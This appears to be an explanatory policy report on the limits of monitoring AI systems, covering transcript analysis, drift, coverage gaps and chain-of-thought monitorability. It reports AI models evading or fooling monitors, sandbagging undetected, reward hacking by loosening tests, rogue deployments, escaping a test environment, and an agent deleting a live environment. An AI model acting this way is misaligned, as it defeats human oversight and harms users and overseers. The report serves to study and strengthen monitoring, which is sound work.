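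The same problem affects a rule against assisting serious crime, because someone can divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Clio was designed to find patterns of this general kind. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In one case, Clio showed that many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinating to abuse the service, and removed them.

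Those requests were easy to group because they resembled one another, but the parts of a divided project may have little in common. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio could miss misuse spread subtly over requests to different models. Because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, it is also a poor way to find a single case of extreme misuse. It also cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, since errors in the process or deliberate evasion could hide it.

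Even a complete set of transcripts is not enough to detect some harms. Rao and colleagues cite earlier researchers who asked how incident reporting could capture a harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. Suppose a chatbot steers users towards savings accounts that pay slightly less than the alternatives. Each user loses a few dollars a year and has no reason to complain. To find the loss, someone would have to compare these users with similar people who had received different advice. The NIST report describes this as a gap in incident reporting but does not estimate how common such harms are. One workshop participant said that finance already has well-developed indicators of harm and that other sectors are still working towards them.

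### Intent and consequences

Whether a system has assisted a crime often depends on what the user plans to do. A locksmith, a novelist and a burglar could all ask how a certain lock fails in the same words, and a monitor that has only the text must give all three the same score. Information like this, which serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, is called dual-use. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio cannot definitively determine a user's intentions, which may differ from how the user presents them. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues repeats this limit but takes it from the Clio paper, so it adds no independent evidence.

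Facts about the user would help. NIST's participants wanted to know whether a system's users were children or doctors, for example, because that changes the stakes. But collecting such facts intrudes on privacy, and knowing that a user is a doctor doesn't rule out criminal plans.

A company is likely to replace the rule with one it can score, such as a ban on giving anyone detailed instructions for certain crimes. This works well when few people have a legitimate need for the instructions, but badly for ordinary help. A fraudster who asks for a polite business letter gets the same letter as anyone else, and this counts as harmless under the new rule.

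Consequences are often just as hard to establish. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Claude scored each one for risk from 1 to 10. One of the riskiest groups, averaging 6.0, involved hidden code for stealing access keys. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests, but it could not confirm this from the records. It also could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered had taken place.

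Records do occasionally show the consequences. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages written by Claude and later returned to say they regretted it. These conversations are valuable evidence that the harm is real, but they don't establish how common it is, because most people probably don't come back to report what happened. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it sees only snapshots of people's interactions and cannot directly confirm harm.

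### Missing and delayed ground truth

Measuring a monitor's errors requires ground truth, which can be systematically missing, as in the recruitment example. After a year or so, the employer can judge whether the people it hired are doing well, but it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. If the system wrongly rejects capable women, the employer has no record of their performance in the job that would reveal the mistakes.

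In other fields the answer comes late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives delays of 30 to 180 days for card fraud, where the answer depends on disputes and investigations, and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. Until then, the lender has its applicants' data and its model's predictions, but doesn't know whether the predictions were right.

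Substitutes that are available immediately can miss real problems. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's concern ratings as ground truth when they checked Anthropic's classifiers. That was a reasonable way to find disagreements, but any mistake both systems made would have remained hidden. User approval is a worse substitute. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than the average conversation. A team that treated approval as proof of harmlessness would have cleared many of the conversations it most needed to examine.

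### Drift and an attempt to detect it without outcomes

Even a monitor that worked well at first can become unreliable through drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or performance. In recruitment, the inputs drift if the employer starts to receive applications from another country. What statisticians call concept drift occurs if the job changes, so that experience which used to predict success no longer does. The applications may look the same as before, but the right recommendations are different.

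Solozobov used 1.37 million loans issued from 2008 to 2018 to test whether a lender could detect drift before it knew which loans had failed. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans, left it unchanged, and compared each later year with 2008 using four measures, which tracked the applicants' data, the model's risk scores, how uncertain its predictions were, and how its confidence was distributed.

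Two of the measures used the population stability index, which sorts cases into bands and adds up (a − e) × ln(a/e) over the bands, where e is a band's share of cases in the reference year and a is its share now. If half the applicants earned less than a certain income in 2008 and three-quarters do now, the index is about 0.27, just above the study's alarm threshold of 0.25. The overall severity score was a weighted total of the four alarms.

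Solozobov ran the measures on the original data and on three altered versions:

| Version | Applicants' data | Loan outcomes | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | "Critical" severity from 2011 |
| Changed inputs | Random noise added, increasing over time | Unchanged | Both stability indexes generally higher than the original; the other two measures lower in 2013 |
| Both changed | The same noise | 2% to 20% reversed | Identical to changed inputs |
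| Changed outcomes | Unchanged | 3% to 25% reversed | Identical to the original |

The two sets of readings were certain to be identical, because all four measures are calculated from the applicants' data and the model's predictions, not from the outcomes. Solozobov therefore presents this as a check on the set-up. It is still a useful illustration, because reversing a quarter of the outcomes changed none of the readings.

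In the original data, ordinary changes in borrowers and lending were enough to produce the highest severity rating, which probably matters more in practice. From 2012 onwards all four alarms were on in every version, so the overall score could not distinguish the added noise from natural change. The two stability-index readings generally rose when Solozobov added noise, while the other two fell in 2013, the year the study presents as representative. Measuring these changes required an unaltered copy of the same year's data, which a lender would not have. The test was deliberately harsh, since few lenders would use a model for ten years without retraining it. Solozobov recommends regular audits against real outcomes to cover the blind spot, but these audits must wait for the outcomes, so part of the delay is unavoidable.

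Monitors that read transcripts have more information than these four statistics provide, but they can fail in the same way. An agent's command to restart a server may be harmless while engineers use the server for tests, but dangerous once a hospital keeps patient records on it. If nothing in the transcript reflects the change, the monitor will give the command the same score as before.

A change in the flagging rate can be equally hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in user feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the increase came from the models, users' trust in AI, or a change in who submitted feedback.

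### The argument that a perfect monitor is impossible

Some writers argue that monitoring has a limit that better data could not remove. They rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program would ever take a forbidden action. For any program M, one could write a new program that runs M internally and takes the forbidden action if and only if M stops. Checking the new program would then show whether M stops. Since this would work for every M, it would contradict Turing's result, so no such checker can exist.

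In *The Two Boundaries* (2026), McCann concludes from the theorem that no monitor can determine in general whether a program's next action will break a policy, unless the monitor restricts which programs it covers. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends the impossibility to AI systems that judge whether a program is harmful, so making the checker more intelligent does not avoid it. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes teaching students that automated moderation and alignment checks can never give total guarantees.

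The argument rules out a perfect general checker, but most monitors have an easier task. Rice's theorem concerns everything a program might ever do, whereas an offline monitor examines a finite record of what an agent has already done. It can check a log for a deletion command in one pass. McCann acknowledges that content filters avoid the theorem by checking outputs one at a time, but also objects that nobody can define "harmful" exactly for ordinary language. That objection is serious, but it concerns the problem of turning a standard into a score, which does not depend on the theorem.

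The theorem also does not establish how often a checker will be wrong, which could be on one program in a trillion or on half of them. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) measured error rates on 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6% of which eventually took a forbidden action. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it had taken no forbidden action by then. The test missed 30.2% of the longest unsafe programs after 8 steps, 2.9% after 16 and 0.2% after 32. With 128 steps or more, it missed no unsafe programs of any length.

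Programs written to defeat a checker gave very different results. Pérez-Acle built programs that run the checker on themselves and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Every checker that answered without running the program for the full time limit was wrong about the program written against it. A time limit makes the question answerable, but a checker that is always right must, in the worst case, do about as much work as running the program to the limit. Random programs are not a sample of what agents write, so neither set of results predicts a real monitor's error rate. But the results suggest that a low error rate on ordinary cases is weak evidence that a monitor will catch an agent trying to avoid detection.

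McCann accepts that several imperfect checks together can be safe enough for many uses, but wants a stronger guarantee where one failure could be severe. In the proposed design, a program cannot act directly and can only submit structured requests to a gate, which allows or refuses each one. This guarantees that the gate applies its policy to every action, though McCann stresses that the policy may still be wrong. In the earlier case of the agent that found a colleague's password, the gate would receive a log-in request with a valid password and would still need information on whether the colleague had agreed.

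Pérez-Acle advises writing rules, where possible, so that compliance consists of something the program visibly does. A monitor can confirm from a record that an agent obtained approval before logging in to an account, but no finite record can confirm that the agent will never misuse one. A company could require approval for every use of another person's account, and a monitor could check this almost without error, although the colleague might still have clicked "approve" without reading the request.

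## Checking which activity the monitor can see

Even a monitor that can check a rule almost without error can't catch violations in sessions it never receives. Anyone assessing a monitoring pipeline therefore needs to know its coverage, the share of the AI system's activity that reaches the monitor. The assessor can't calculate coverage from the monitor's log alone, because the log contains only the sessions that arrived. They have to count the system's activity from another source and compare that count with the log.

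### How to measure coverage

The check starts with a list of every place the system runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment to customers. These categories are a reasonable start, but each covers many separate systems. Customers alone can reach Anthropic's models through at least seven products and platforms, some run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026).

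Training and testing need their own entries. Much training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing well. During those attempts it may run code and issue commands much as it would for a customer. Testers sometimes switch protections off on purpose and may work on somebody else's computers. Both were true of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, when its models reached the internet through a mistake in a third party's test environment.

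A list that staff write from memory will leave things out. The assessor should check it against records kept for other reasons, such as cloud bills and lists of active access keys and of servers that hold the model's weights. A "rogue deployment" would be an especially serious omission. METR, a research group that assesses the risks of advanced AI, uses the term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Nobody would put a rogue deployment on the list, but if it ran on the company's own machines, it would leave traces in the computing records.

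The assessor then estimates how much activity happens in each place. Sessions are the easiest unit to count, but they can range from a single question to two days of work by an agent. Counting actions or computing time accounts for this difference but takes a little more effort.

For each place, the assessor also has to establish what share of activity the company records, what share of those records it keeps until the monitor runs, and what share of the kept records the monitor examines. Coverage is the product of the three, so if a company records 98% of sessions, keeps 90% of those records long enough and has the monitor examine 80% of what it keeps, its coverage is about 71%. A manager who knows only the first number could honestly tell a regulator that the company logs nearly everything. Records can also go unexamined for some time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents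 in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company found its July incidents by going back through stored transcripts.

Companies may mean different things when they say activity was "examined". A monitor might receive a model's final answers without the commands it issued, or only the first part of a long session. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, from probes on the model's internal activity up to automated investigation, followed by a human response. An assessor should ask for the coverage of each layer. A quick check of all traffic and a thorough check of a small part of it both count as monitoring, so a company could quote the coverage of the quick check while describing the quality of the thorough one.

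The assessor can test the resulting figures by running a few hundred harmless, specially marked sessions in each place and counting how many reach the monitor. This tests only whether records arrive, not whether the monitor would recognise harmful behaviour in them.

### Why one overall percentage misleads

Suppose a company monitors 99% of its customer traffic but very little of its training and testing. All the numbers here are invented.

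| Where the model runs | Sessions a week | Share monitored | Actions per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer traffic | 100 million | 99% | 4 |
| Staff use | 2 million | 95% | 100 |
| Training | 5 million | 2% | 100 |
| Testing | 0.5 million | 10% | 200 |

The company monitors 94% of its sessions, mostly because customers account for 93% of them. It monitors only about 51% of actions, because training and testing sessions are much longer. Both percentages are correct, and a company that had to publish just one would presumably choose the higher one.

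A regulator would care more about how much of the harmful behaviour reaches the monitor. Suppose models try to break out of the environment they are running in once in every 100,000 training or testing sessions, but only once in every 10 million sessions elsewhere. The company should then expect about 65 attempts a week, 55 of them in training and testing. About 12 of the 65 (18%) would reach the monitor. If the monitor flagged 90% of the attempts it examined, it would flag about 10 a week and miss the other 55.

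The share of harmful cases that the company's monitors flag is the sum of w × c × d over all the places on the list, where w is the share of all harmful cases that occur in a place, c is the coverage there, and d is the monitor's detection rate there. An overall coverage percentage leaves out d and replaces w with each place's share of ordinary activity. The company can measure ordinary activity but can only guess at w. A more sophisticated average would still depend on that guess, so it seems better to publish a separate figure for each place. GovAI recommends this, asking companies to report the fraction of model outputs they monitor across different types of deployment.

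An overall percentage is also a poor guide to what a company should fix. In the example, raising customer coverage from 99% to 99.9% would cover another 900,000 sessions a week, but only about one more attempt every 11 weeks. Monitoring half of the training sessions would cover 24 more attempts every week.

The example assumes that harmful behaviour is concentrated where coverage is low. This is plausible for escape attempts, because testers remove safeguards and set hard tasks, and a model in training is still learning what it should not do. It would be a poor assumption for fraud, because most fraudsters are presumably customers. A company might also defend its priorities by pointing out that a misbehaving model in a sealed training environment can do little damage. That is a fair argument as long as the seal holds, but seals sometimes fail, as they did in the July incidents.

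### What leading developers have disclosed

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest outside look at monitoring inside AI companies so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings on monitoring. The companies' systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the public can't tell whose monitoring was weaker.

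The most specific evidence came from a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR judged that they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. Since the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This conclusion rests on a hypothetical and on a test at one company. It also assumes that the monitor receives the model's reasoning wherever the model runs, so it does not apply where, for example, a company does not monitor training.

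METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A company has to notice something before it investigates, so this limited reassurance depends on how much agent activity its monitoring covers. The findings describe February and March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down over the following months, so the findings may well be too optimistic by now.

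OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the remainder came from custom or local set-ups. In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The 99.9% figure could have been accurate throughout, because training runs are not internal coding traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) treats monitoring during training and monitoring of internal deployment as separate topics, which makes it easy to ask for separate figures.

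In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures, including the oversight of agents. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the proposal, says the company put its coverage for August 2026 at 100% and the share it blocked at 0.002%. The company's count of its agents for that month covers only its most-used internal platform, so outsiders should ask whether the 100% does too, and whether it includes training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, discusses offline monitoring during training and evaluations under a separate heading.

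Even complete coverage shows only that some monitor examined everything. Park notes that to check whether the oversight works, outsiders would also need the detection rate for known kinds of misbehaviour and independent attempts to get past the monitors. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. To verify the coverage figure, these evaluators should probably start by rebuilding the list of places from bills and server records, because an honest mistake is most likely in the company's own list.

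GovAI knew of no company other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about its offline monitoring. For Google and Meta, the public has little information beyond METR's general findings.

### Activity outside any one company's records

A developer can monitor its own training runs if it decides to pay for it. Once it publishes a model's weights, however, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer receives no transcripts. A hospital that runs the model on its own servers can monitor its own use, and a cloud company that hosts the model can monitor its customers within the limits of its contracts. But someone who runs the model at home to commit fraud has no reason to monitor anything, and a law requiring developers to report their monitoring coverage would not change that.

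Nobody can say how much of an open-weight model's use happens outside its developer's monitoring. The developer can count downloads, but one download might lead to a million sessions or none. If the developer reports 100% coverage, that figure can refer only to the copies it runs itself.

Monitoring is also harder when a company builds a product on another company's model, because each company sees only part of the activity. Suppose a travel firm builds a booking assistant this way. The model's developer receives the text the assistant sends to the model and the model's replies. The travel firm knows what was in the customer's basket, what the customer paid and whether there was a complaint. Both could report full coverage of their own records without noticing that the assistant was adding insurance nobody had asked for. Rao and colleagues report that a workshop participant complained of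 being unable to see what outside applications would do with an organisation's data.

An agent's activity can be scattered even more widely, with requests going to one company, code running on a second company's servers and files saved with a third. To follow one session, an investigator has to match the three logs, which requires a common identifier for the agent and reasonably accurate clocks. Agent identifiers are not yet standard, according to Rao and colleagues, and one participant wanted a shared layer for monitoring and security that would work across providers. Gaps in the logs also add up. If each company has complete records for 95% of sessions, and their gaps are unrelated, an investigator will find a complete set for only about 86% of sessions.

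Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, which means the developer does not store their prompts or the model's responses. A real-time monitor can still check each request, so its coverage may be complete. An offline monitor has nothing to examine, and nobody can investigate new questions about past activity later. This is a particular problem for detecting stolen accounts. Anthropic says that the theft of business customers' credentials is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, and a company needs some record of normal behaviour to recognise what is abnormal.

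Anthropic's proposed solution is to keep the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. The company developed the arrangement with more than 100 business customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it offered eligible customers zero data retention on two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The arrangement should preserve evidence that would otherwise disappear, but because the customer controls that evidence, an assessor needs to find out how long the customer must keep it and who may read it after an incident.

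When staff use AI for work through personal accounts, the AI provider holds the record under a private person's name, and the employer has no record. If staff send 30% of their work queries this way, an employer that monitors every session on its approved tools covers only 70% of its staff's use of AI for work, but will probably report 100%. The employer could roughly estimate the gap with an anonymous survey. Banning personal accounts for work might reduce their use, or it might just make staff less willing to admit to it in the survey.

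### Privacy and grouped summaries

Companies could close some of these gaps by recording more, but that would expose more people's information. Transcripts can contain medical questions, trade secrets and the names of people who never used the system. Promises to business customers may prevent a company from sharing its logs even where the law allows it. Removing names doesn't always hide who someone is. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details in an incident report could help a third party work out who the user was, even if the agent's identifier revealed nothing.

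The usual compromise is to publish summaries of grouped data. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, for example, found that its coding agent was working on its own for longer. A regulator could use data like this to see how common a type of use is, whether it is growing and which industries rely on it. That would help the regulator decide where to send inspectors and which rules to write first.

Clio would not help much in deciding whether a company broke a rule in a particular session. Its weakness with rare cases comes from the same grouping that protects people's privacy. Suppose a tool reports only groups of at least 500 conversations. Forty conversations in which users sought help with a weapon would either be merged into a larger group or not appear at all. Lowering the minimum to 20 would reveal them, but it would also reveal many other small groups whose members a determined reader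 might identify. The Clio paper calls this a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Where to set the minimum is a policy choice. A regulator that wants to hear about rare and severe cases probably needs a separate channel, such as incident reports.

Summaries also have the same gaps as the records they come from. If a company summarises only the conversations it keeps, it leaves out customers with zero data retention, who may include the banks and hospitals that a regulator most wants to know about. A regulator that receives only the summary cannot check it. An examiner on the company's premises could partly remedy this by drawing a few hundred conversations at random and comparing them with the published groups. This would intrude on the privacy of some users, but far fewer than if the company handed over its logs.

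### What a regulator can see from outside

Private companies hold most of the records that could establish what an AI system did. Developers have transcripts, written reasoning, and training and testing logs. Cloud providers know how much computing each customer uses and can often tell which outside addresses the customer's machines contact. Inference providers, which run models and answer requests to them, have the request traffic, including traffic to any open-weight models they host. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) point out that the cloud providers and companies selling access to models are not the ones now monitoring for AI safety risks.

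The paper examines what outsiders could detect if an AI system were operating outside human control. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and open-source intelligence (intelligence work using publicly available information). It lists 12 kinds of observable trace and rates each for how feasible it is to collect and how useful it would be. Six of the 12 appear here.

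| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users share of a system behaving badly | High | High |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or a system copying itself | Low; high with regulatory access | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
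| Activity in public code repositories | High | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements. Bollinger and colleagues state that their frameworks have not been validated against a real loss of control, because none has been confirmed. The third row is the most interesting for a regulator because feasibility rises from low to high with legal access. This suggests that the power to demand data would help more than better analysis of public sources.

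The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents from transcripts that people posted publicly. These can show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs, because people post the conversations that surprised them. The collection also contains almost nothing about training, testing or what agents do inside AI companies.

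Bollinger and colleagues put the most weight on network traffic to inference providers. They reason that an agent with advanced abilities has to send each step of its thinking to one of a few cloud providers, so someone watching those routes could notice it. They say outsiders could do this without privileged access, which seems doubtful. A regulator would not see most of this traffic unless network or cloud companies cooperated, and Bollinger and colleagues themselves call for formal data-sharing with infrastructure providers. The reasoning also fails for models that run on local hardware, and they accept that outsiders will be able to see less as systems move there.

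Public information can also show damage without showing its cause. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned a routine bug fix. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the live environment as the most efficient solution, and the service was down for 13 hours. Customers could notice the outage immediately, but without the agent's records it would have looked much like any other.

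Computing use is probably the best physical evidence available to an outsider, because large numbers of chips are hard to hide and somebody has to pay for them. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A regulator could compare the number of chips in use with what the company says it is running. If a data centre has 10,000 busy chips and the declared projects account for 9,000, the company would need to explain the other 1,000. If ten chips are running a few agents that nobody authorised, the discrepancy is only 0.1%, too small to distinguish from ordinary accounting errors. This check is therefore much better at finding a large undeclared training run than at finding the small rogue deployments that METR thought plausible.

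The total also doesn't show what the chips were doing. Anthropic reported that safety research took 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Park explains that to verify that figure, outsiders would need Anthropic to give them its category definitions and let them rerun its classifier on a random sample of the work.

A regulator could rely on an independent assessor who has been inside the company, but the assessor may not be free to share what they learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

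## Monitoring a model's reasoning and internal states

A complete log of an agent's actions may not show why the agent took them. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent edits the test that revealed the bug. The same edit could correct a mistake in the test or be reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring. If the agent first wrote in its chain of thought that it could not find the bug and would loosen the test instead, a monitor with access to that reasoning can identify the edit as reward hacking.

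*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already monitors reasoning to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour, including by agents working inside the company. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI laboratories, calls the method promising but imperfect, since some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. It also warns that the method may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their other decisions affect it.

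### How much access to the reasoning helps

METR tried to measure the benefit in a preliminary study in January 2026. It gave each agent an ordinary software task and a secret side task, such as installing a program that the main task did not need. The monitor knew only about the main task and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else. METR used six main tasks and nine side tasks, and set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of runs without a side task.

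The monitors caught an average of 52% of successful side tasks by OpenAI's GPT-5 when they saw only its actions, and 80% when they also saw its reasoning. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average rose only from 72% to 78%. METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, which may explain part of the difference. The monitors also had less room to improve on Claude because they already caught most of its side tasks from its actions alone. METR first reported a gain of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, about twice the corrected figure it published in July 2026.

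Detection rates rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's. When monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, the agent's ability relative to the monitor's seemed to predict how often the agent succeeded unnoticed. A company that upgrades its agents but keeps the same monitor should therefore expect its detection rate to fall.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact numbers. The task set was small, and the 5% threshold depended on about six of the 120 innocent runs. METR had not trained the agents to hide their side tasks, and most made little effort to do so, which probably inflated the monitors' scores. Some side tasks also consisted almost entirely of thinking, with a short answer written to a file at the end, so even a very good monitor could hardly catch them from the actions alone.

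### Defining and measuring monitorability

Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that a monitor can work out what the model is doing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes actions, outputs and any other available evidence the monitor can use. Guan and colleagues define monitorability more narrowly, as a monitor's ability to predict some property of a model's behaviour from the model's reasoning or internal state. The monitor can fail because the relevant information is missing or because it can't understand that information.

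A monitor can use a model's reasoning even when it leaves out some of what happened inside the model. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model doing long multiplication that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the reasoning. This makes monitorability easier to measure than faithfulness, which is the degree to which the written reasoning matches the model's real computation, because nobody can observe that computation directly.

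OpenAI's evaluation suite contains three types of test, which *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes:

- **Intervention tests** add an outside influence, such as a hint that points to a wrong answer. The monitor has to judge from the reasoning whether the hint affected the model.
- **Process tests** check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a problem, such as the theorems used in a physics question.
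- **Outcome-property tests** ask the monitor to predict something about the final response, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task that has no honest solution.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the suite's main score, g-mean², as the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, despite its perfect detection rate.

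Intervention tests need a correction because a model may give the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. Suppose it gives a certain wrong answer in 20% of attempts without a hint and in 50% with a hint pointing to that answer. The hint then accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points, or three-fifths of the wrong answers in the hinted attempts. In the other two-fifths, the hint had no influence for a monitor to detect.

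Even when a hint has no effect on a question, random variation will make the effect look positive about half the time, and the monitor will then lose marks for missing an influence that did not exist. Guan and colleagues therefore split the 30 attempts they make under each condition, using 18 to decide whether the effect is large enough to count and the other 12 to calculate the score. If they used the same attempts for both, the questions that passed would tend to be those where chance had exaggerated the effect.

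The correction changed one of OpenAI's findings, from a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in an evaluation). Monitorability had appeared to fall late in a training run, but the new method showed that after about 600 training steps the model was hardly sandbagging at all, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect. A regulator who had seen only the original graph could have concluded that the model was learning to hide its reasoning.

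Output length also affects the score, since longer reasoning usually gives a monitor more evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore compares Beam with a similar-sized model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at similar output lengths and with the same monitor. The two models matched on the process tests, and both scored poorly on conformity.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a check that takes less effort. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They found that the leading models of late 2025 scored highly on hard problems. They present the check as a measure of ordinary behaviour, to use alongside tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

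### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports worrying September 2026 results from tests of evasion. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Monitorability also fell for full-context monitors, which receive both the reasoning and the actions, as OpenAI's live monitoring system does. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

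In some tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave and measured how often monitors noticed:

| Astra's instructions | Detected from reasoning alone | Detected from the full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy system, with no mention of a monitor | 100% | 100% |
| Attack the decoy, knowing that a monitor reads its reasoning | Substantially lower | 100% |
| Fail questions about dangerous knowledge and avoid detection | Below 11% | Close to zero |
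| Fail coding tasks and avoid detection | Zero | 2.1% |

In the second test, OpenAI mentioned the monitor without asking Astra to hide anything, and Astra wrote much less. The full transcript was enough to catch every attack on the decoy because the actions themselves were incriminating.

The sandbagging results are more serious, because a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. A monitor that read Sol's reasoning had caught nearly all of the deliberate failures on the knowledge questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. This weakens the tests that developers and governments use to decide whether a model is dangerous, since those tests depend on the model trying to do well.

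The last two rows of the table do not show that adding actions makes a monitor worse, because the monitor that read only the reasoning checked specifically for sandbagging, while the one that read the full transcript was the first layer of OpenAI's general system. All four rows measure what Astra can do under instruction, not what it tends to do. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that some of the evidence for this good behaviour also comes from reading Astra's reasoning. The drop in monitorability therefore makes these results less certain too.

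### The conditions that make reasoning informative

Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the model needs to write it to do the task. OpenAI tested this by giving Astra secret maths problems that each took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to solve, alongside ordinary programming work. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor with the full transcript detected this every time. OpenAI infers that Astra probably cannot conceal complex reasoning in text that looks unrelated, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

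The inference goes somewhat too far because, as *Astra is hard to monitor* argues, a model can benefit from writing things down without writing anything incriminating. Someone planning a crime might write train times in a diary that the police read, without writing why they need them. The monitor in the maths test had also been told to look for irrelevant maths, which a monitor in ordinary use would not be.

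Models can also do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. AISI estimated how long a person would need to solve the competition maths problems that a model gets right half the time without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's system card lists AISI's estimates as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, gives later figures of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 for the models tested before it. AISI cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

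The written reasoning must also reflect what drives the behaviour. Researchers cannot check this directly, so they test how well a model can control its reasoning when asked, for example by leaving out a certain subject. OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* in March 2026, but six months later Astra controlled its reasoning in 60.9% of cases where that reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Control weakens as the reasoning gets longer, so monitoring may still work some of the time on long tasks.

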